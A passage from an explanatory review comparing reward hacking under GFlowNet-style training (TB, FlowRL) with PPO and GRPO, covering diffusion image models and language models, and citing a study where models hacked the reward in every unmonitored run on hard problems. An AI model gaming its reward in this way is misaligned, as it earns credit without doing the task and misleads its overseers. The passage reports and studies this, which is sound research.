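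*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) adds a second score to experiments of this kind: ImageReward, another model trained on human preferences. As the baseline methods' Aesthetic Scores rose, their scores for how well images matched their prompts fell sharply. The paper's own method, which doesn't use a GFlowNet loss, reached an Aesthetic Score of 8.04 and kept its ImageReward close to the original model's. Adding a KL penalty raised ImageReward and diversity but lowered the Aesthetic Score, an effect that weaker optimisation could also have.

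### Language models

Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no measured rate of reward hacking for language models trained with TB or FlowRL. Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and diversity results for FlowRL, but these don't show whether it exploits a faulty reward less often than GRPO does.

Bartoldson and colleagues discuss the problem more directly. One of their tasks is summarising Reddit posts, with summaries scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. They write that maximising a learned reward can lead to spurious modes, poor performance and low diversity, and that a KL constraint, which their TB loss includes, addresses this. They therefore attribute the protection to the reference model, which PPO with a KL penalty also uses.

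Researchers do measure hacking rates for other training methods. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the model learned to hack the reward in every unmonitored training run on a hard set of problems, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set. The paper suggests that easier problems let the model earn more reward by answering correctly. A comparison between FlowRL and GRPO would therefore need to use the same problems, as well as the same model and reward.
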